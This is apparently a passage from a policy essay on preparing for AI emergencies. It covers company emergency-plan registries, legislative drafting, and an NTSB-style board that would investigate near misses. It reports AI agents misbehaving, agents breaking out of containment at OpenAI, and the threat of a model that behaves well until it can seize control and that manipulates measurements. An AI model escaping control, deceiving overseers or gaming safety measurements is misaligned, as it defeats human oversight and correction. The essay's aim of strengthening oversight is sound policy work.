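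They tried this on four threats: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. Coordinating government bodies and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities they assessed were indispensable, so lacking any one of them could make the whole response fail. These results are very tentative and, for now, less valuable than the method, because the team had time to rate only 13 of 65 abilities and at most two people rated each one.

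Companies would need plans as well. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry where AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state what they would do in specified emergencies. The authority running it could find gaps and conflicts, such as two organisations each expecting the other to cut off a model's computing power. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised.

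Mengesha expects companies to resist, because each pays for its own preparations while everyone shares the benefit, and because a vague promise leaves it more freedom later. Companies could also file impressive plans that would not work. Regular exercises would expose some of these plans, especially if the organisers did not reveal the scenario beforehand. After Three Mile Island, American utilities had to test their evacuation plans as well as write them.

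After the November 2026 elections, Wiblin argued that overriding President Trump's veto of a strong AI law would probably take another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face, so he wants people to draft careful legislation now. He also expects that after such an incident the public would be angrier and many more legislators who know little about AI would get involved. A draft that only specialists can explain might then lose to a simple slogan such as "ban superintelligence".

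Congress may also pass a ready bill that does not fit the disaster, as it did with the 1962 drug law. Drafters can reduce this risk with little effort by checking whether each bill would have covered past incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, might not have covered the July attack. Drafters would still have to imagine new dangers, so a bill should let officials change the technical details after an investigation.

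### If the first disaster is final

The hardest objection to an investigation board is that it would be useless if the first major AI disaster were too destructive to recover from. The NTSB could learn from thousands of accidents, but a board that waited for a major AI accident might never have the chance to investigate it.

The board's value therefore depends on studying near misses, and there are already enough of these to start. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of cases of AI agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and outsiders to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' findings. A board could choose cases by how close they came to serious harm and which safeguards failed, rather than by how much damage they did. Congress would have to widen Markey's bill to allow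 this, and the board would need the reports that Moran's bill would send to the Commerce Department.

Near misses have prompted useful warnings that did not always reach anyone who would act. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox understood the Davis-Besse incident more than a year before the problem recurred at Three Mile Island, and OpenAI's staff found and cleaned up an escape before the agents broke out again. The NRC had the power to demand answers after Davis-Besse but did not make sure that other plants learned of the danger. An AI board that could require a written answer to each recommendation, as the NTSB can, would at least make warnings harder to ignore, though a regulator would still have to force a company to act on them.

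Some dangers may produce no recognisable near miss. An AI agent capable enough to seize control might also be capable enough to behave well until then, so neither a reporting duty nor an investigation board would reveal the danger. Trigger laws can take effect without an accident, but only if they rely on a measurement that the model cannot manipulate. Prepared plans would help only if people detected the danger in time to respond. To guard against a danger this hard to detect, a government would have to require precautions before it had evidence that a particular model was dangerous, much as drug companies must test a medicine before anyone knows whether it is harmful.
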